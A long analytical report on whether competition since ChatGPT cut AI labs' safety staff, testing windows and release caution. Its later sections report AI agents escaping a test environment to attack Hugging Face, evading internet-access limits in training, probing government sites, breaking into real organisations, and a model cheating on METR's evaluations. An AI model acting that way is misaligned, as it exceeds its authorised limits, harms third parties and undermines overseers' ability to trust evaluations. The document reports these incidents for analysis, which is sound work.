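The end of Superalignment removed fewer people from safety work than the announcement suggests, and its launch had also added fewer. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one. The launch was therefore only a modest gain in safety researchers, even if the team's dissolution is counted as a loss of 25.

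The resignations were a more definite loss. Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by late August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Goldman named ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and another co-founder, John Schulman. Adding Kokotajlo brings the named departures to 11, compared with the roughly 14 his estimate implies, so his figure is plausible.

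The estimate comes from one former employee, who made it four months after leaving. It covers people who worked on the dangers of future systems, but not those who worked on the safety of the models OpenAI was already selling. Some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but did not give its own count.

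The share of OpenAI's technical staff working on AGI safety probably fell by more than their number did. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information, estimates that OpenAI's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 97% a year since 2022 (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). At that rate, it would have grown by about 57% in the first eight months of 2024. If the AGI safety group fell from 30 to 16 in that time, its share of the technical staff fell by about two-thirds. This calculation is rough because OpenAI may have grown faster or slower than its average that year.

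### OpenAI's later safety teams

OpenAI went on to close or rearrange most of its other specialist safety teams:

| Team | Work | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Control of future superintelligent systems | July 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI moved the remaining members, about 25, to other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | Until October 2024 | Economic research moved to OpenAI's chief economist; the rest of the staff went to other teams |
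| Mission Alignment | Keeping OpenAI's work in line with its stated mission | September 2024 to February 2026 | Its leader became chief futurist, then left in July 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and designing safeguards | From October 2023 | In July 2026 its work was in the hands of separate leaders for each risk; OpenAI denies disbanding the team |
| Safety Systems | Preventing misuse and harm from current models | Still exists | Reports to a research executive since July 2026 |

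OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. He said that the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, would take over the economic research, but according to Fortune (2024) he did not specify where the other staff would go. Gizmodo described Mission Alignment as apparently the successor to Superalignment, which closed in May 2024. The two teams are similar mostly in name. Superalignment did technical research that needed large amounts of computing power, and Mission Alignment was not set up to replace that work.

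In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had led OpenAI's Safety Systems for two years, announced that he was leaving. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became Vice President of Research and Safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of Safety Systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article from the same month, quoted a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often.

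Chen's remark suggests that headcount alone doesn't show whether a safety team can keep up with its work. A team of constant size can fall behind if its company releases models more often.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied the report, but the two sides agree about the new arrangement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Senior researchers now handle biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement separately, and they all report to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether this is still a team. The practical issue is whether anyone below Jain is responsible for assessing all of a model's risks together.

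There are reasonable arguments for this kind of integration. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* pointed out that a separate safety team often sees a model after developers have made many of the important decisions. Researchers who sit with the developers can catch problems earlier. But a separate team can act as a check on people whose job is to make the model more capable. Integration probably helps most with faults that the developers also want to fix. It is riskier when the safest choice is to delay a release, because the person weighing the delay may also be responsible for research progress.

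OpenAI lost several other senior people in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of its AI safety teams, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. Bakalar had been the company's only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide, so her departure leaves OpenAI without one until it fills the post.

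In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to their raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

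David Robinson also left OpenAI and explained his decision in The Atlantic, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* ("The head of OpenAI's safety department has left the company"). It is doubtful that he was head of safety, since OpenAI had named Jain to that role in August.

Long lists of departures can mislead readers about safety investment because they omit new hires and give most weight to well-known leaders. OpenAI may employ more people on safety in late 2026 than it did in 2022, given how much the company has grown. The evidence much better supports the narrower conclusion that OpenAI has repeatedly dissolved teams that stood apart from its product and research organisation, and has lost many of the people who specialised in the risks of future systems.

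### Google

Google had two groups of safety staff. One checked products against the company's AI Principles, and the other, at DeepMind, studied severe risks from advanced AI.

In January 2024 Wired reported that Google was splitting up its Responsible Innovation team, a small group that reviewed the company's projects for ethical problems. Google moved most of the members to Trust and Safety, the department from which it had drawn people for its chatbot effort in December 2022. Headcounts would show a near-total loss for the old team and a gain for Trust and Safety, but not whether the reviewers still had the authority to delay a product.

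Members of DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, or about 90% altogether. They put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted. If the growth rates are the same however members are counted, the team had about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. Some of the growth may have come from the merger with Google Brain rather than new hiring.

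The safety team's share of DeepMind's staff probably rose too. Zeki estimates that DeepMind's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 27% a year since 2022, more slowly than the safety team grew in 2023 and 2024. The comparison is imperfect because the 27% is an average over a longer period, but the gap is too large for a moderate error to reverse.

In the same month, DeepMind had between 30 and 50 people working on long-term risks, and Kokotajlo thought OpenAI had about 16. Both companies faced intense competition, and Google had even declared a "code red", so rivalry alone cannot explain why DeepMind's group grew while OpenAI's shrank. Google had a large, profitable business and could easily afford a few dozen researchers, and DeepMind had no crisis like the one in OpenAI's boardroom.

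These figures also leave out people at Google who worked on the safety of current products. In 2024 DeepMind's wider safety organisation had a separate team for Gemini and another that studied how to align AI with people of differing values. The boundary between teams has since become harder to draw, because more of them now work on severe risks. In 2024 the AGI Safety and Alignment team still did much of that work itself. By July 2026 "a huge number of teams across Google" were doing it, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026).

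Shah and Farquhar, who belong to the team, also said its members used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because those problems took a lot of effort and seemed poor guides to future dangers. Now one group designs methods that should also work on future systems, then helps the Gemini teams adopt them. The team has also worked with Google's security staff to monitor AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) inside the company.

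If commercial pressure were shaping safety work, one would expect a shift towards products. Shah and Farquhar gave a different reason for the shift. They think today's models probably resemble the ones that will soon speed up AI research, so progress on today's models should carry over. If AI speeds up research within a few years, work not yet applied to real models will come too late. Both explanations predict the shift, so it is weak evidence for either.

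### Meta

Meta began to disperse its responsible-technology staff before ChatGPT's launch. In September 2022, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others who looked for possible harms in new products. ChatGPT came out almost three months later, so competition with it cannot have been the cause.

In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. Most of its members joined the generative AI product group that Meta had set up that February, and others moved to an AI infrastructure team. Meta said the staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

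This fits the idea that ChatGPT drew staff towards products, because most of them joined a group that was part of Meta's response to the new market. But the move also makes it hard to measure how much safety work was lost. A researcher who used to examine fairness across Meta's systems might still do safety work, such as testing a chatbot for dangerous answers, or might now improve the chatbot's general quality, which is mostly not safety work. Even if everyone carried on with similar tasks, Meta lost a group that could examine its AI systems from outside the teams that built them.

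Meta has also replaced some human review with software. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of product changes for risks to privacy and society. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still review new and complicated ones. Such automation reduces the number of reviewers without necessarily reducing the number of reviews. Whether safety suffers depends on how well the software identifies cases that need human review.

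### Anthropic

Anthropic is the hardest of the four to judge by counting safety teams, because it presents the whole company as a safety project. Its total staff has grown extremely fast, though from a small base. Zeki estimates that its research and engineering headcount has grown by 152% a year since 2022, which means multiplying by about two and a half each year. At that rate, Anthropic would have to multiply its safety staff by 16 over three years to keep the same fraction of its technical staff on safety.

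Anthropic has added prominent safety researchers. It hired Leike to lead a new safety team in May 2024, within weeks of his resignation from OpenAI, according to Improve the News' *Anthropic hires former OpenAI safety lead to head up new team* (2024). Schulman followed that August but left after about six months. The number of safety staff at Anthropic has very likely risen, but it is much less clear that their share of all staff has.

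In 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That is at least three times as many people as DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team had in 2024. Companies under pressure usually move people the other way, towards new products.

Only part of this work counts as safety investment. Better security can stop thieves from copying a dangerous model or attackers from taking control of it, and privacy protects users from harm. Reliability mostly means keeping a service running, which paying customers demand. The transfer is good evidence that a company in a fierce race can take many engineers off new features. It is weaker evidence that a company can do the same for research into risks that no customer notices, because the three purposes Anthropic chose all help it keep business clients.

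### Researchers who change companies

When a safety researcher moves from one developer to another, the first company's safety investment falls and the second's rises, but the industry's total stays the same. OpenAI lost an experienced leader when Leike left, but he continued to work in the field. A history that covered only OpenAI would leave out his new employer's gain.

The most systematic figures on such moves come from Zeki, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies in August 2026. The figures cover all technical staff, not safety staff specifically, and they rely on public information, so they may miss some people. The last column, calculated from the growth rates, shows the factor by which a company's safety staff would have to grow in three years to remain a constant share of its technical staff.

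| Company | People hired for each one who left | Yearly growth in technical staff since 2022 | Growth in safety staff needed over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 16 times |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 7.6 times |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not given | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | 12 (second quarter of 2023), 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 2 times |

When companies grow this fast, safety's share of staff can fall even if no one decides to cut it, because there may not be enough experienced people to hire. OpenAI seems to have foreseen this shortage in 2023, when it invited machine-learning experts with no background in alignment to join its Superalignment team.

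Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, 60% went to three rivals: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including large cash offers, potentially valuable shares at OpenAI and Anthropic, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Competition moves technical staff directly through pay, as well as indirectly through each company's priorities.

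Whether a company is losing specialists depends on how many people leave and join, as well as on the specialists' share of each group. Zeki found that 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers specialised in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, compared with 15.6% of its new arrivals, and called this a net loss. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, so for every 100 departures it lost about 19 such specialists and gained about 31. Their share of the staff may have been falling while their number rose. A report that safety researchers make up more of a company's leavers than of its recruits would also need to be checked against the total numbers leaving and joining.

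When safety researchers move between companies, overall safety can improve or suffer. Where they work matters less if they publish their results or if companies copy each other's methods, but it matters a great deal if they spend their time inspecting their own employer's models. A company with few safety specialists probably loses more when one leaves than a company with many gains by hiring that person. Concentration is also a concern because, in Gan's model of racing labs, a single careful lab does little to reduce a danger that all the labs create. If safety researchers were concentrated at Anthropic, fewer people would examine the other companies' models.

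Competition for staff can also push companies to do more safety work. Many skilled researchers care about AI risk, so a company with a poor reputation for safety may have to pay them more or lose them to a rival. Leike's move to Anthropic is a plausible example. Economic models of AI races mostly leave out this incentive. Customers who will pay extra for a safe product create a similar one, but researchers may also value work on long-term problems that customers never ask about.

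### Layoffs and hidden safety work

Another difficulty is that ChatGPT launched during a wave of job cuts. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs on 9 November 2022, three weeks before the launch, and another 10,000 the following March. Google's layoffs came in January 2023. Technology companies had hired heavily during the COVID-19 pandemic and now faced slower growth and higher interest rates. Teams that brought in no revenue were vulnerable to cuts even without competition from a rival's chatbot.

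The layoffs therefore confound a simple comparison of responsible-AI staff in early 2022 and late 2023, because some of the cuts would have happened without ChatGPT. The problem is worst for Meta and Google, which were large companies with established ethics teams. It is much smaller for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were growing quickly throughout. OpenAI lost AGI safety researchers in 2024 while the rest of its technical staff was expanding, so general cost-cutting is a poor explanation for that loss.

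Counting only specialist teams causes the opposite error, because it misses most of the safety work done inside product groups. An engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for malware may have no safety title and may spend only part of the week on this work. Companies needed more of it as they turned research projects into products. Counting every such engineer as safety staff would exaggerate just as badly, since many of them mainly make the product more useful. A better measure would be the hours people spend on preventing harm, whatever their team, together with the processor time they use. OpenAI's 20% promise was an unusual attempt to commit publicly to a number of this kind, and even its own safety researchers did not know how to calculate it.

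## Release decisions and testing time

Delaying a product is often the most expensive thing a safety team can ask of its company, so decisions about when and how to release a model are better evidence of a company's priorities than staff numbers are. Google loosened its product reviews within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and OpenAI cut testers' time with a new model from months to days. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted or paused work on some of their most capable models while still competing hard.

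### Google's faster reviews

Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives that included Dean and the chief legal officer, Kent Walker, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out. An internal slide presentation from the following weeks outlined plans to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features, according to Deccan Herald's reprint of a New York Times article, *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*.

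According to The New York Times, Google also said in the slides that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing AI. It used a fast-track process called the "Green Lane" to push the employees who check whether new technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. It also wanted development teams to do their own reviews. Altman responded on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful.

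Google lowered its standards more for some products than for others. For the search chatbot, it prioritized factual accuracy, safety and getting rid of misinformation. For other products, it planned to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output, for example by blocking certain words, rather than prevent it. The slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's main risks, all of which could lead to court cases against Google.

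*Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, reports that Google scored each product in several categories to decide whether it was ready for the public. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the Responsible Innovation group that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100% on child safety. On "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch, instead of 99%. If the score was the share of test cases a product passed, this would allow 15 to 20 times as many failures.

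Google then asked employees to try Bard before its release. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third found that its scuba-diving advice could kill someone. In February 2023, nearly 7,000 people viewed an employee's internal message asking Google not to launch Bard. In March, members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. According to Bloomberg's sources, Gennai overruled them, and Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards as an "experiment".

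Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. She had added more risks to the reviewers' list and sent it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* reports that she also defended the decision by saying that Bard was a preview and that Google did not typically put demos through those review steps. An anonymous former Google employee rejected that explanation.

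These reports are stronger evidence that competition affected safety work than the staff transfers are. Google's leaders changed its review process weeks after ChatGPT's launch, explicitly to release products faster. But two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary under the old process, apart from some Google Cloud products and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Some staff also thought that Google had tested Bard enough and that it was safer than rival chatbots.

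Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, doubted that the company's earlier caution came from its ethics staff. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a reprint from The Washington Post, she argued that Google had been slow because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation. ChatGPT gave it one by threatening its core business. If she is right, competition removed a commercial reason for waiting, and Google's ethics reviewers had little power even before ChatGPT.

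Pichai later estimated ChatGPT's effect on Google's timing, saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He said the product still had many issues and that people would not have accepted it from Google.

It is unclear which date Pichai was counting from. Bard opened to the public almost four months after ChatGPT, so if he meant a few months after ChatGPT's launch, Google roughly kept to its schedule. If he meant a few months after Bard's launch, competition brought Bard forward by that much. The later date fits better with the reviewers' conclusion in March that Bard wasn't ready. However, Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, told The Washington Post that the company had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022, which would mean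 that Google was already late when Bard opened. Pichai also had a reason to suggest that Google had been close behind OpenAI all along. On any of these accounts, ChatGPT changed the release date of Google's first chatbot by a few months at most.

### Anthropic's decision to wait

In the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 employees, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to keep testing Claude internally instead of releasing it. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for Time, reports that he feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told Perrigo, but added that it wasn't clear-cut.

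Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a two-person version of the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described. Anthropic tried being careful alone, but in his view the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that act responsibly.

In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, Amodei said that holding back Claude probably gained the world a few months and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. The decision could hardly have gained more time, because it could delay the race only until another company released a similar chatbot, and Amodei said that a couple of others could already see how powerful the models were. Anthropic did get something in return, because many people concerned about AI safety took the decision as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money.

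Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Releasing a model only when it adds little to what people can already use is a reasonable rule for a company that does not want to speed up the race. But the rule allows more capable models each time a rival releases one. Under this rule, ChatGPT's release made Claude's acceptable, and if every other company followed it, one company willing to go first could determine how soon the rest released their models.

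Anthropic soon reached the frontier. Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable model then available to the public. Critics told Perrigo that building such models intensified the competition regardless of the company's safety research.

### Meta's withdrawn demo and open models

Earlier in the month ChatGPT launched, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a model that could summarize scientific research. Meta withdrew the demo after three days because critics found the summaries inaccurate and sometimes biased. ChatGPT also made things up, but OpenAI kept it online. Meta probably learned from the contrast that people would forgive a chatbot's mistakes more readily than it had thought, at least if the chatbot came from a smaller company.

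Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that the company's chatbot BlenderBot had been boring "because it was made safe", and he blamed too much caution about content. For example, Meta had directed BlenderBot to change the subject when a user asked about religion, while ChatGPT would discuss religion and even write prayers.

Meta employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI projects faster, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Before a launch or a research publication, employees had to answer questions about the risks, including how outsiders might misinterpret the work. Public relations staff reviewed some projects, and compliance staff checked them against a 2011 privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. A faster process could therefore have reduced protection for the public, for Meta's image, or for both. Pineau replied that Meta wanted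 efficient reviews but that its priority was to make the right decisions.

Meta then let people download the weights of its Llama models, which made testing before release more important. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and people need them to run a copy. Meta could take Galactica offline within a day, but it can't recall copies of a model that are already on other people's computers. Users can also retrain those copies, for example to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Testers therefore need to check what such a model can do after retraining.

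The Llama releases are weak evidence of how competition affects caution, because Meta was already sharing its work openly before ChatGPT existed, including BlenderBot's code and training data. ChatGPT may have given Meta a new commercial reason to release models openly, since a free model can take customers from rivals that charge for theirs.

### How long testers had

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4. The Financial Times' sources attributed the change to OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's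 *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a current tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

An earlier case involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The company's Preparedness team had to test whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack. Three people told The Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance and that testers had to fit these evaluations into one week. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

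The figures for Anthropic cover only outside testers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on the company's own documents, that external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. It also reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

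OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives a much longer period for another kind of testing, red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave:

| Model | Testing window | Who tested | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Up to six months | Testers; the reports do not separate staff from outsiders | Sources of the Financial Times |
| GPT-4o (2024), catastrophic risks | One week | OpenAI's staff, with human evaluators they had arranged | Three anonymous people and an OpenAI representative, in the Sun Journal |
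| GPT-4o (2024), red teaming | Early March to late June, partly after the launch | More than 100 outsiders | OpenAI |
| o3 (2025) | Days | Staff and outside groups | Sources of the Financial Times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | One week | Outsiders | Anthropic's documents, cited by Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | One week; less for two organisations | Outsiders | Anthropic's documents, cited by Charnock and colleagues |

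Testing time fell by somewhere between about 60% and 96% from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The range is wide because these windows don't all measure the same thing. The higher figure comes from comparing GPT-4's six months with GPT-4o's one week, but that week covers only the catastrophic-risk tests. The lower figure instead uses the roughly ten weeks that red teamers had early versions of GPT-4o before the launch. It understates the cut because the red teaming concentrated on the model's new voice features, which OpenAI released later.

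GPT-4 is also an imperfect baseline. OpenAI released it in March 2023, so six months of testing would have started around September 2022, before ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI therefore planned most of that testing before the race began. GPT-4 is the only model in the table from that time, and if its release was unusually cautious, later releases could look hasty by comparison. The figures also cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show what happened at Google or Meta.

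The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most external evaluations, which is four times as long as a week of access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that companies had given external evaluators longer access in some recent cases, but still typically gave them days rather than weeks.

### Less scrutiny or faster testing

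According to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators who have one to three weeks can usually find only the obvious problems. They can try standard prompts and run existing tests, but they rarely have time to design a new test, build the software that lets a model attempt a long task, or repeat a test that went wrong. A model may therefore score low only because the evaluators failed to bring out what it could do.

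Some problems also take a long time to appear. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that, according to one person involved in testing GPT-4, testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the process. A one-week test would have ended long before then.

Teams testing later models could reuse many of GPT-4's tests. Companies can also shorten testing by adding people. Fifty testers working for one week put in almost as much labour as two testers working for six months. This works well for jobs that people can divide up, such as trying thousands of harmful requests, but badly when each step depends on the one before. For example, a tester who notices something odd may have to design an experiment to explain it, then another to check the explanation.

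In its reply to the Financial Times, OpenAI argued that its testing was efficient, saying it had automated many of its tests. Heidecke, who then led Safety Systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

An anonymous representative of the Preparedness team defended the GPT-4o testing in more detail. The team had started practice runs weeks before the launch and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that there would be little time to analyse them. The representative said that one week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat it. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said the company would allow more time in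 future.

Within a year, the Financial Times reported that testers had just days to test o3. OpenAI may have kept Held's promise for the models in between. But the people who ran the GPT-4o tests had called a one-week schedule a mistake, so efficiency alone doesn't explain why the company returned to a similar one.

The strongest evidence of reduced scrutiny is that OpenAI apparently didn't run fine-tuning tests on its newer models. Testers can estimate the worst a model could do if misused by fine-tuning it, or training it further, for example on material about dangerous viruses. This takes special data, time and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only for older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model from early 2025, mentioned that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve one biological task but gave no such result for newer models.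 OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning and that it followed best practices and documented them openly.

Automated tests are easy to rerun, but evaluation can still be slow because people have to interpret the results and decide which successes are real. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating by the model. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

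### Which version the testers saw

A long testing period helps less if the company changes the model after the tests. Developers keep training a model until shortly before release and save copies called checkpoints along the way. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI's testers sometimes evaluated a checkpoint instead of the finished model. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released. Outsiders would need access to both versions to settle the disagreement.

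GPT-4o's red teamers also worked on changing versions. Ten people tested early checkpoints, 30 tested versions with the first safeguards, and 65 took part in each of two later phases, the second of which used final candidates. The versions changed partly because OpenAI used the testers' findings to improve the safeguards. Such early testing can prevent harm, even though it can't certify that the final product is safe.

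Charnock and colleagues warned that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer apply to the released version. A company could reduce this problem by giving testers an early version for several weeks and the final one for a few days, to confirm that nothing important had changed. It could also finish the model and delay release until testing is done, but competition discourages that delay.

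OpenAI's Preparedness team agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the last-minute tests of GPT-4o revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This plan would have let the company keep its launch date without releasing a model it knew to be dangerous, but it would not have helped if a rushed test had missed the danger.

By 2026 some outside evaluators were getting better access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the notes it writes before it answers. These notes can help evaluators tell whether a model failed at a task or refused to try. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model, so METR must have had access before the launch.

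As a condition of this access, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Evaluators with more access to a model may therefore have less freedom to report on it.

### Restricted, paused and cancelled releases in 2026

Competition does not seem to always push companies to release models sooner. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, although it planned to make the model generally available within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) attributes the limited release to a request from the US government. Anthropic also restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models.

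In its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the level of hacking ability it considers most dangerous. It began releasing the model to selected organisations on 3 September. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities, and the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

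Restricting access costs a company less than delaying a release. OpenAI could still sell Astra to most of its customers while withholding the most dangerous functions. Companies under competitive pressure are therefore likely to prefer restricting access, which can work well as long as the restrictions hold.

The pauses were more disruptive, and they followed actual incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. In September an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a broader pause on all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools such as web browsers. The Associated Press linked the broader pause to earlier incidents in which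 agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks in internal tests. This is the clearest example described here of a company under competitive pressure giving up a product because of its own test results.

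Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests that people had set up incorrectly. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic stopped the evaluations because the tests themselves had become dangerous, although by the usual measures this counts as a cut in safety testing.

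These decisions show that a developer can stop valuable work when no law requires it. They are weaker evidence that it would do so before anything had gone wrong. After a public incident, a company that carries on risks lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of business customers, so a pause can also serve its commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic had their incidents within weeks of each other, so slowing down put each at less of a disadvantage because a main rival was doing the same. OpenAI's August pause also kept Astra off the market only briefly, as the rollout began less than eight weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

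The incidents also make the testing window a less complete measure of safety than it was in 2023. A chatbot like Bard could mislead the public only after its release, so testers had until launch day to find its faults. But agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and another agent got around its internet limits while still in training. For models that can act on their own, some of the most important safety checks must happen before the testing window opens.

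## Safety policies and published reports

Between ChatGPT's launch and February 2025, all four companies adopted their first safety frameworks, which are written policies on what safeguards a model needs if it has certain dangerous abilities. Writing these frameworks and running the tests they require is safety work the companies were not doing in 2022. But the frameworks also set out when a company may lower its safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour, and those clauses became more permissive between 2023 and 2026. Meanwhile, developers began publishing less about some of the ordinary harms of their models.

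### How a safety framework works

A framework consists of if-then promises. The company picks a kind of catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold by describing a model ability that would make it much more likely. It tests its models for signs of that ability. If a model crosses the threshold, or the tests can't rule that out, the company must have particular safeguards ready before it releases the model. For the most dangerous abilities, it must have them ready before it develops the model any further.

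OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each danger. In biology and chemistry, a model is "High" if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training make a known weapon. OpenAI must then guard against such misuse before release and protect the model's weights from theft, since a thief could remove the other safeguards. A model is "Critical" if it helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological weapon without human help when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

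The frameworks apply only to very large harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and Anthropic's first policy used a similar definition. The frameworks don't cover bad legal advice from a chatbot or bias against some of its users.

### The first frameworks

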